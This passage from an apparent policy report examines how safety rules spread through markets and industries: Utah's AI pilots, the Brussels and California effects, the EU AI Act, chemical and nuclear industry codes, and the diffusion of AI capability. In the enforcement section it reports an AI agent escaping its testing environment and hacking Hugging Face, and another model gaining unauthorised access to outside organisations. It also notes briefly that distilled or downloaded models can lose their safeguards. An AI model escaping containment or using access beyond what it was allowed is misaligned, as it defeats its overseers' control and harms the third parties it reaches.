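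If the pilot succeeds, it will be partly because of its setting. The patients are adults who chose to use an app, and the AI is not allowed to treat anyone who has severe acne or is pregnant. The AI relies on a face scan, and Utah's population is whiter than that of the United States as a whole, so another state would want to know how well the scan works on darker skin. Utah also has an office for supervising such pilots, a network of clinical advisers and a law that lets the state suspend its own rules. The federal regulator did not intervene in Utah's earlier renewal pilot, as the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A state that gave the same permission without a supervising office would be taking a greater risk than Utah.

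The stages give Utah a way to measure the effect of attention, which most of the Chinese pilots lacked. If physicians examine the monthly sample as carefully as they examined the first 100 cases, and if the sample is random, the state can compare the AI's error rate under heavy and light supervision. A raw count of reported errors would be misleading because it would fall when physicians checked fewer cases, even if the AI got worse. Sampling can still miss a repeated error. If the AI makes the same subtle mistake with five patients in a month, a random 10% sample has a 59% chance of missing all five. The American consumer group Public Citizen objects to this kind of design in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) because human review stops being continuous.

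In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the renewal pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the state found that the pilot was operating safely and declined to suspend it.

*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, the Utah Department of Commerce press release that launched the renewal pilot, includes the line "We hope other states follow Utah's lead." Texas, Arizona and Delaware had already created their own sandbox frameworks when Hooper Lundy wrote about the new pilot, so they can't have been waiting for its results. A state that wants to learn from Utah could start by repeating the first stage of the acne pilot, with 100 of its own patients and two of its own physicians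 checking every prescription.

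## How large markets export their rules

Smoking rules burden only the businesses inside a town, and small American cities held back from them partly because they feared losing restaurant customers to the next town. Competition can also encourage regulation when a rule covers which products people may buy, because it burdens every company that sells there, wherever its factories are. A carmaker can't avoid California's exhaust standards by moving production to Nevada, for example.

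Few companies will give up a large market, and some will follow its rules elsewhere too. The government that set the rules doesn't have to persuade anyone abroad that they work.

### One version or two

The process starts when a large market sets a stricter rule than others have. Companies that sell there weigh the profit from staying against the cost of complying, and most stay. Each then has to decide whether to make one version of its product for the whole world or a separate one for the strict market. One version is cheaper when

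*cN* < *F*

A company saves money by following a strict market's rule everywhere when the extra cost per unit, multiplied by the number of units it sells elsewhere, is less than the cost of keeping a second version. Suppose a rule adds $100 to the cost of a car, and a company sells a million cars a year outside the strict market. Building those cars to the strict standard costs an extra $100 million. If a second production line with its own testing would cost $150 million, the company builds every car to the strict standard. This spread of a rule through companies' own choices is called the de facto effect.

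The company now bears the cost of the strict rule on its sales at home, while rivals that sell only at home do not, so it has a reason to ask its own government to impose the rule on everyone. If the government agrees, the rule becomes part of another country's law, which is called a de jure effect.

Companies may also resist any law that conflicts with the one they already follow. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022) gives the example of LinkedIn, whose algorithms for recommending job candidates learn from a single worldwide network of users. Because of this, LinkedIn would struggle to satisfy two incompatible sets of rules, and its owner, Microsoft, would probably lobby against the second set.

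A rule has to be stricter than other countries' rules to have any effect abroad, but a strict rule can be too expensive for companies to follow everywhere. If the rule adds $300 to each car instead of $100, building all the cars to the strict standard costs an extra $300 million, and the company is better off making two versions.

### Bradford's conditions

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set rules for the world in this way. *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) lists five conditions for it and applies them to the EU's AI Act. The Act bans a few uses of AI and puts detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, with the strictest for models that pose "systemic risk". The table compares a car with a model of that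 kind.

| Condition | A car | A large general-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Market size: companies can't afford to leave | Met in California and the EU | Met for companies that want European customers |
| Regulatory capacity: officials can write and enforce the rule | Met, since inspectors can measure exhaust gases | Uncertain, since agreed technical standards are late |
| Stringency: the rule is stricter than those elsewhere | Met for much of California's history | Met for models with systemic risk, less so for simpler systems |
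| Inelastic target: companies can't escape by moving | Met, since buyers stay where they are | Met, since the Act applies wherever people in the EU use the output |
| Non-divisibility: separate versions cost too much | Partly met | Met for training, often not for features |

The last condition is the hardest for both products to meet. Even a factory product can be divisible, since American carmakers for years sold one version of some models in California and another in the other 49 states.

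For an AI model, the cost of offering two versions depends on when in development the rule takes effect. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that if a rule changes a basic feature early on, a company that wants two versions has to maintain two sets of technology from then on, which makes *F* large. Tests for dangerous abilities also spread easily to other markets. A company pays for them once, however many countries it sells the model in, so *c* is close to zero.

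Having a person review each decision costs money every time someone uses the system, and a company can drop the review outside Europe without building anything new. Brookings expected developers of hiring software to keep performance logs everywhere, since logs are cheap and useful, but to skip human oversight where no law required it. If Brookings is right, other countries will get the cheap parts of a safe practice first and may never get the rest.

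The Act also gives companies some room to avoid its rules. Almada and Radu note that a company can declare that its system isn't high-risk after all, and no outside body has to confirm this. Developers of the largest general-purpose models have less freedom, because which rules apply to them depends on the Commission or a fixed threshold, such as the amount of computing used in training.

### California's cars

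The older version of this idea is the California effect, which the political scientist David Vogel named in *Trading Up* (1995). Since 1967, federal law has stopped all American states except California, which had already begun to regulate exhaust, from setting their own exhaust standards for new cars. California has to apply to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver. Since 1977, other states have been able to adopt California's standards instead of the federal ones.

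Congress later raised the national standards towards California's. The effect also reached Europe, where German carmakers that already fitted catalytic converters for American buyers supported stricter rules, while French and Italian companies that sold mostly small cars at home resisted them. The companies divided roughly as the political step in the mechanism predicts.

Carmakers have recently lobbied in the other direction. In 2025 Congress took away California's authority to ban sales of new petrol cars from 2035, after Toyota, General Motors and others asked for relief from the state's rules. California is challenging this in court. The carmakers' position fits the inequality. A catalytic converter is a modest addition to a car they already make, whereas the ban would have made them sell a different kind of car, at a much higher *c*, to buyers who might not want it. They also had years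 of petrol sales left to protect and hadn't yet paid the full cost of switching.

In June 2026 the EPA tried to go further. It said that four other waivers, one of them from 2009, should have gone to Congress as regulations, which would let the Senate repeal them by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The waivers covered cars, trucks and garden equipment. *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the move, if successful, would bar California indefinitely from regulating exhaust emissions, and that a later president could not easily restore its powers. In September federal judge Beryl Howell accused the agency of "Orwellian doublethink" and blocked the move.

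The order is a temporary injunction (Beamer, 2026, *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California’s Vehicle Pollution Standards*). In November the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and other senior Republicans asked an appeals court to overturn it (Shepardson, 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*). California's market is as large as it was before these disputes, but its influence over cars has always depended on federal permission. If California loses that permission, the states that adopted its standards lose those standards too.

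### Europe's data law

The EU can regulate its own market without anyone's permission. Its best-known regulatory export is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018 and limits what companies may do with personal data. Many websites worldwide began asking all visitors for consent, not only Europeans, because one process was simpler than two. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, adds that Apple and Google adopted the GDPR's standards for their global markets. The law also influenced California's privacy act of 2018 and Brazil's data protection law of 2020.

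The GDPR also spread in a way that was closer to coercion. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can issue an "adequacy decision", a finding that another country protects data about as well as the EU does. Companies can then move personal data from Europe to that country freely. Japan already had a data protection law but had to accept supplementary rules for European data before it received its decision.

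Some governments copied the GDPR because their companies already followed it, and others because they hoped for an adequacy decision. The law is therefore a poor guide to what market size alone can achieve. The AI Act offers no equivalent reward, so fewer governments will probably copy it.

### The forecast for the AI Act

In August 2022, two years before the Act became law, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that both kinds of Brussels effect were likely for parts of it. They thought companies would apply the high-risk rules abroad for medical devices, some systems for managing workers and certain legal software, but that this was less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional, and for government uses. They also expected other governments to adopt some rules like the EU's, with China more likely to do so than the United States.

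Most of the de facto forecast is still untested, because the high-risk rules haven't taken effect. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus has moved the main group to 2 December 2027 and the rules for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of the standards in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

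Siegmann and Anderljung expected a Brussels effect partly because they considered the EU skilled at writing and enforcing regulation, so these delays weaken their case. Politics also contributed to the delays, and Crum describes pressure from the US government and European companies to pause the Act. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and argues that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and gave the EU more time. The EU may still be somewhat committed to the Act, but a company in another country has little reason to adopt a rule early when the EU has postponed it.

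The rules for general-purpose models have moved faster and have applied since August 2025. Siegmann and Anderljung analysed the 2021 proposal, which didn't include these rules, but they anticipated that lawmakers might add some and that developers of these models might comply worldwide. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have agreed to follow at least parts of a voluntary EU code of practice on the rules.

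### Citing the Act and following it

The broadest evidence on companies comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation's analysis of 2,973 companies worldwide. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports that 47% of the companies that cited the Act in their disclosures were headquartered outside the EU. American companies were the largest national group among these, at 35%, although the United States has no general federal law on AI.

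The 47% is a share of about 205 companies. Only 13% of the sample, about 387 companies, had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those cited the Act. About 96 of the companies citing it were based outside the EU, including about 34 American companies. Those 96 made up roughly 3% of the whole sample. The Foundation describes the effect as visible but "not yet broad-based".

The Act also covers foreign companies whose AI systems people use in the EU. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, distinguishes this legal reach from the voluntary adoption Bradford meant. An American software company that cites the Act may only be obeying it for its European customers. To show a de facto effect, the Foundation would need to know whether the company also follows the Act for customers outside the EU, such as those in Texas.

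A company that cites the Act doesn't necessarily follow it. The data come from public disclosures and survey answers, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, and a company can easily write a sentence about the Act. Companies that cite it tend to have a clear AI strategy and board oversight, and the non-European ones do better on this than the European ones. But only 12.4% of all the companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those hadn't worked out how to do it. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than a quarter checked whether their AI could harm employees' rights.

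Thomson Reuters, citing the Foundation's research, gives a similar figure: 76% of companies that publish an AI strategy show no evidence of a policy for checking the quality of their training data. Some may check it without saying so, but companies report the things they can do once at head office much more often than those they must do for every system, as the cost inequality would lead one to expect.

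### Few governments have copied it

The de jure forecast, that other countries would pass similar laws, has been less accurate. CEPA, a think tank that studies European and American policy, surveyed other countries' plans in about 2025 and found few that resembled the Act. Peru had passed laws that echoed it, though analysts doubted that Peru could enforce them. Canada and Brazil had drafted similar frameworks but had not finished them. The UK, Japan, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland had all chosen lighter approaches. Norway was adopting the Act, but it belongs to the EU's single market and adopts much of the EU's law anyway.

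South Korea shows how a rule can become weaker when another country adopts it. Its AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, borrows the EU's language of risk and transparency but doesn't require an outside audit before launch. The largest fine is 30 million won, or about €21,000, compared with up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover under the EU's Act. Crum would see this as an example of countries watching one another and borrowing selectively, which he thinks describes AI regulation better than the Brussels effect does. That seems right so far, though a serious accident could still lead legislators to look for a ready-made law.

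Some critics don't want the Act to spread. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, calls the export of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism". It argues that poorer countries end up with rules they had no say in, which take up the time of scarce officials and favour large Western companies that can afford to comply. As of January 2026, only two of the EU's 16 adequacy decisions had gone to developing countries, Argentina and Uruguay. Kenya, India and South Africa had adopted laws like the GDPR without getting one.

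Part of ITIF's evidence is weak. It cites a study that attributes output losses of 9.1% in South Africa and 7.8% in Indonesia to data restrictions, but the study covers 2013 to 2018, and the GDPR took effect only in 2018. Laws copied from it can't have caused most of those losses. ITIF also cites research finding that countries with adequacy decisions increased their digital trade by up to 14%, which suggests that matching the EU's rules can help a country's trade. Having no rules also does harm, and an opinion article in The Brussels Times, *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, argues that the harms of AI often fall on the people least able to challenge them.

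However, the trade gains went only to countries that the Commission approved, so they do little for Kenya. The objection is strongest where a government copies a law that it can't afford to enforce, because its companies bear some of the costs and its citizens get little protection. Almada and Radu think the Act protects fundamental rights poorly because it treats violations of them like product defects, and they worry that countries short of technical expertise may copy this weakness.

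### The first enforcement

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. The first test of this power concerns two incidents from that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

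Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the office's first requests went to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

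Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission would say only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Act's exemption for research poses a legal difficulty. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers this.

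The answer matters outside Europe because a company tests a model once, for all its markets. If the Commission can demand safer testing, American laboratories will have to change how they work in America, and people everywhere will benefit. If the exemption covers testing, the Act will apply to what the companies sell in Europe but not to the stage at which these accidents happened. For a company that makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, a fine of 3% of worldwide sales is 15% of its European sales. The threat of such a fine is a good reason to comply, but a company that expected to pay it every year might do better to leave the EU market.

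### Where the mechanism stops

A company that doesn't need the market can ignore its rules. Suppose that 20 companies can build a hazardous AI system and 12 of them want European customers. Even if all 12 follow the EU's rule worldwide, it covers 60% of the companies. Stricter enforcement can't reach the other eight, who may sell only at home or work for their own government's army. Stricter enforcement could even lower coverage if it drove one of the 12 out of Europe.

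Companies that stay can still make a separate version for one region. The Brussels Times article describes American companies that redesigned only their European services in response to earlier EU laws. Brookings expected companies to do the same with AI systems built separately for each customer or language, and with phone apps, which they often already adapt to each country. Almada and Radu add that the Act's outright bans will hardly spread beyond Europe, since a company can withdraw a forbidden system there and go on selling it elsewhere. A developer can also release a model in other countries first and finish the work that Europe requires later, which leaves customers in those countries without the safeguard for some time.

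Freely downloadable products are even harder to regulate this way, because the threat of losing a market only works on sellers. The EU can require a company that wants European customers to test an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, before publishing it. But someone in another country who downloads the model, removes its safeguards and runs it at home has no European sales to lose.

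## Safety codes that spread within an industry

A company can lose customers and political support because of an accident at another company's plant. This gives an industry a reason to write safety rules for itself, as AI companies have recently begun to do. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that the codes appeared in industries that the public and the government distrusted. The chemical and nuclear industries both adopted codes after disasters, with very different results.

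### Responsible Care

Canada's chemical industry launched a code called Responsible Care in 1985, the year after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American trade association adopted it in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop counted versions in 45 countries by 2000. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling put the number at 53 when it looked for models the oil industry could copy after its 2010 disaster.

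Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls also showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so careless companies damaged the reputation of careful ones.

The American code had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for results. For example, companies had to keep reducing their waste, but they decided by how much, and using less paper in the office could count. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). A board member described the association's approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

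### Members and non-members

King and Lenox used the pollution reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About a tenth of the companies were members, but they owned roughly a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

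Large companies, well-known companies and those that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. From 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, but that test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were more confident that the code had not sped up improvement than that the code had slowed it down.

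The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over these years, but this isn't good evidence that the code worked, because members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while the rest of the industry began improving faster. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's progress to other causes, mainly public pressure and more efficient production.

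Members may also have improved slowly because the companies that joined were the ones that found pollution hard to reduce. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for influences that made a company more likely to join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. An earlier version of the paper gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead the whole company to join, but would not by itself change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If plants like the one in Louisiana pollute more or less when their owners have such outside reasons to join, the code is the likely cause.

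By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of decline. The Dow comparison is unreliable if companies apply the lessons of one plant at another, but that would make membership look better than it was. A bigger reason for doubt is that the earlier version, with fewer plants, found no clear average effect. The evidence that the code failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that the code increased it.

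The same researchers found a more favourable result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69.3% reduction. The estimate relies on regulatory pressure over pollution as an outside reason to join, so it is too high if that pressure also led companies to replace old equipment. A simpler comparison of members with similar non-members gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants, about 15% of the same baseline, which would still save $180 million a year.

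The code may have worked better on accidents than on pollution because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Companies may have adopted the parts of the code that served their interests and neglected the rest.

### Why weak firms join

King and Lenox describe a code without penalties as a potential "smoke screen". Without a code, companies respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders can learn something from the differences. Once the companies all belong to the same programme, it is harder to tell the good ones from the bad. A member that has an accident can also argue that it was following accepted practice. Companies with poor records benefit most from both effects.

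If nobody checks compliance, the companies with the most to gain from joining a safety code can be those that don't intend to follow it. Suppose that each year membership costs $0.5 million in dues, and saves a dirty company $5 million in lawsuits and bad publicity and a clean company $1 million. The clean company already does what the code requires, while the dirty company would have to spend $4 million a year to do it. The clean company therefore gains $0.5 million a year by joining. The dirty company gains the same amount if it joins and complies, but $4.5 million if it joins and does nothing.

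To make the dirty company do the work, the code has to satisfy this condition:

chance of getting caught × loss if caught > cost of doing the work

If the only penalty is expulsion, the company loses at most the $5 million that membership saves it. The association would have to catch the company more than 80% of the time for the expected loss to exceed $4 million (0.8 × $5 million). If the loss were $100 million, a chance of being caught of just over 4% would be enough.

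The National Commission thought Responsible Care had succeeded through peer pressure, with executives of leading companies using industry meetings to urge others to comply. If so, the pressure had too little effect on pollution. *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of the programme from the Criminology Research Council, argues that most firms may comply voluntarily only if somebody enforces the code on the few that would otherwise take advantage of them.

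### Adding outside auditors

The American association replaced the programme's old codes with a new management system, and from 2005 it required members to have an outside body certify that they followed the system. King noted in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in helping the programme "achieve its promise".

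Later evaluations give little support to that view of the reform. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period. These results don't rule out a small benefit, but a large one should have been visible.

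One likely explanation is that the auditors checked companies' procedures rather than their results. An auditor can confirm that a company has a waste reduction plan, trains its staff and holds regular reviews, and still learn little about whether its waste has fallen.

ISO 14001, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for environmental management, has the same weakness. An organisation sets its own environmental targets, and an outside auditor certifies its system for pursuing them rather than a particular level of pollution. Chemical companies can get a combined certificate for ISO 14001 and Responsible Care. The chemical industry's results are therefore a reason for caution about ISO 14001, though they don't show whether it works in the many other industries that use it.

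### Inspection by rivals

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set safety standards and check that its members met them. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the main book on INPO, Joseph Rees judged the institute a surprising success. The title refers to the utilities, because an accident at one could ruin the rest.

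The National Commission described INPO's methods around 2010. A team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years and spent two weeks there. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on long-term loan from utilities, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team watched the staff at work and tested operators in simulated emergencies. INPO discouraged checklists because it didn't want plants to treat safety as ticking boxes.

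INPO then graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the utilities' chief executives and revealed every plant's grade. Those responsible for a plant with a 4 had to explain themselves on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown. At the meeting's dinner, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a 1, and a former executive compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award.

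The industry's mutual insurer also charged lower premiums to plants with good grades. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and it would probably have lost its cover anyway. No utility had ever left INPO. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) states that INPO had never needed to suspend a member either.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them, stood behind INPO. King and Lenox recall that Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where they had found employees asleep on the job. More inspections, meetings and letters didn't fix the problems, and the NRC ordered the plant to shut. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan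 for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO helped to remove the managers, but it needed the NRC to close the plant.

The table compares INPO with Responsible Care before its reform.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About a tenth of chemical companies | Every American nuclear utility |
| Who checks | The company itself | INPO staff and employees of other utilities |
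| What they check | Management practices | Practices and the plant's actual performance |
| Who learns the result | The trade association | Other chief executives, the insurer and, for serious problems, the regulator |
| Cost of failing | Gentle pressure | Higher premiums, lost jobs or a shutdown |

INPO raised both factors in the earlier condition, the chance of getting caught and the loss that followed. If a reactor normally produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, sold at $40 each, its owner loses almost $1 million in revenue for every day it stands idle.

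Compliance also pays for itself to some extent. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, said that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown, or "scram", costs roughly $10 million (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). Preventing scrams therefore saves a utility money as well as reducing risk, while a chemical company may not save money by cutting emissions that the law allows.

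### How much credit INPO deserves

In the early 1980s, a typical American reactor produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median was above 91%, and most plants had no automatic emergency shutdowns in a year. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen to about a seventh of their 1980s levels.

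Plants had largely kept these gains at the end of 2024, according to more recent INPO figures in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. But scrams rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years, and INPO was struggling to meet its target of halving serious equipment and operating failures from their 2021 level.

These figures show that the plants improved, but not how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Even without INPO, Three Mile Island would have frightened managers, and the NRC was regulating the same plants. Wolak and Taylor list INPO as one of several reasons for the industry's success in managing risk.

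Ownership also mattered. About half of American reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to independent power producers after states reformed their electricity markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared them with the other reactors and found that safety improved after the sales. INPO oversaw both groups, so it can't easily explain the difference. A more likely reason is that an independent producer loses revenue whenever its reactor stops. But the sales came too late to explain the improvement of the 1980s.

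Outsiders also can't check INPO's judgements, because it keeps its reports on individual plants confidential. INPO argues that staff wouldn't speak frankly otherwise, which is plausible. But the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has accused it of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and asked whether an organisation funded by the industry can be impartial.

Even so, the case for INPO is stronger than the case for Responsible Care. INPO's inspectors looked at what plants did, and at Peach Bottom a bad report had consequences. The two codes differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which feature mattered most, but the chemical industry's experience after 2005 suggests that outside checks achieve little on their own.

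### Inspection across borders

The 1986 accident at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, showed that nuclear operators worldwide also depended on each other's safety. In 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which organises similar peer reviews. INPO runs one of WANO's four regional centres, in Atlanta. That centre's members include operators in Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa, China and the United Arab Emirates.

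The standards changed little as they spread to other countries. INPO and WANO have published a joint set of performance objectives, which WANO's review teams of 18 to 25 experts use to assess both American and foreign plants. American plants now alternate these reviews with smaller visits by INPO. WANO's Atlanta centre also advises new operators during construction and startup, as it did for the four reactors at Barakah in the United Arab Emirates. New operators can therefore learn the practice before they have a working reactor, which is the best time to bring them under the standards.

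The penalties did not spread abroad as easily. WANO is not backed by an international regulator that can close a plant, and its members don't share the American utilities' insurer. A bad review has consequences only if the operator's managers, insurer or government act on it. Supervision is also somewhat lighter abroad, since the Atlanta centre sends performance summaries to American plants twice a quarter and to its foreign plants once a quarter. INPO aims to give WANO all its main guidance, but American export controls have increasingly limited what it can share.

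Comparing members of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) could show whether peer inspection works without strong penalties, because they share standards but answer to different regulators. Outsiders can't easily make that comparison because the inspection results are confidential. The Japanese company that ran the Fukushima plant belonged to WANO when a tsunami caused meltdowns there in 2011, so membership did not guarantee safety. But one disaster can't show how many accidents the inspections prevented elsewhere.

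### Newcomers to nuclear power

INPO's complete coverage depended on the industry being small and stable. INPO had 27 members in 2007 and 22 in early 2025, each with an expensive plant to protect. Dozens of companies now want to build new kinds of reactor in the United States, and most have never built one.

Camacho reported in April 2026 that several of these startups were reluctant to join INPO. Of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to rules designed for large plants before the NRC had decided how to oversee very small ones. That concern is reasonable, but companies that wait may form their habits before they join. INPO was in talks with many other developers.

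By 4 July 2026, four privately developed reactors in the pilot programme had started a chain reaction, according to a newsletter from TRTR (2026), an association of research reactor operators. The companies used a government approval route that bypasses the NRC's usual review. The reactors ran at essentially zero power, which limits the danger, but the companies started them without the regulator that gave INPO much of its force.

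The NRC also plans to inspect existing plants less often, partly because its chair thinks the industry's own safety culture is strong. If that culture depends on the regulator's presence, fewer inspections could weaken it.

In July 2026 TerraPower, which is building a 345-megawatt reactor in Wyoming, became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026). Others may follow when they need insurance, since insurers consult INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

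## How quickly the technology reaches other users

A nuclear reactor takes years to build and is hard to hide, so the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has time to reach new operators. An AI model is a file that anyone with suitable computers can download the day a developer publishes it, which leaves far less time for safe practices to reach new users.

### Channels of spread

Technology can spread without the first holder's help. A rival can work out the same technique independently, and knowing that it works gives the rival a reason to try. Spies can also steal it. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, partly because it had stolen designs. To use a stolen AI model, a thief needs its weights (the numbers learned in training) and enough computers to run it.

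The technology also spreads when developers publish their methods. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They thought that by then such knowledge spread mainly through employees who changed jobs.

The first holder keeps more control when the technology spreads through sales. A government that sells armed drones can attach conditions to the contract, though it may not enforce them. An AI company that sells access to a model keeps the weights on its own computers, so it can watch for misuse and close accounts.

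Customers with access to a strong model can use it for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends the strong model many thousands of questions and trains a weaker model to give similar answers. The weaker model gains some of the stronger one's abilities without the full cost of developing them, but it doesn't automatically gain the safeguards. It learns to refuse dangerous requests only if the developer includes refusals among the answers, and the original company's monitoring doesn't transfer.

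A developer can also publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Pilz and colleagues call this irreversible because the developer can't get the copies back.

### Falling cost

Even if nobody published, sold or stole anything, a capability would still spread as it became cheaper. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better chips do more calculations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer calculations for the same performance. Pilz and colleagues combine the two:

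*p* = *a*(*h*(*i*))

As a developer's money buys more calculations for training, and the same number of calculations produces better performance, a given level of performance costs less and more actors can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A fixed budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect, and this lets the richest actors reach capabilities nobody has had before.

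By their figures, the number of calculations a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, while the number needed for image recognition has halved every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost of a capability every six and a half months. As a rough example, suppose a large laboratory spends $100 million to reach a new capability, while a mid-sized company has $5 million to spend and a group of hobbyists has $50,000.

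| | At the start | After 28 months | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the original capability | $100 million | $5 million | $50,000 |
| Who can afford it | The laboratory | The company too | The hobbyists too |
| What the laboratory's $100 million buys, at the original prices | $100 million | $2 billion | $200 billion |

The hobbyists eventually get the original capability, but by then the laboratory is far ahead without having raised its budget. As long as all the budgets stay the same, the company remains 28 months behind.

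In practice, the leaders' budgets have grown. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest investors doubled their spending on training every two years. At that rate, the laboratory would spend $200 million on its next model after two years. The company could afford to match that model only once the cost had fallen fortyfold, which would take 35 months instead of 28.

The leader's advantage shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further spending has made little difference.

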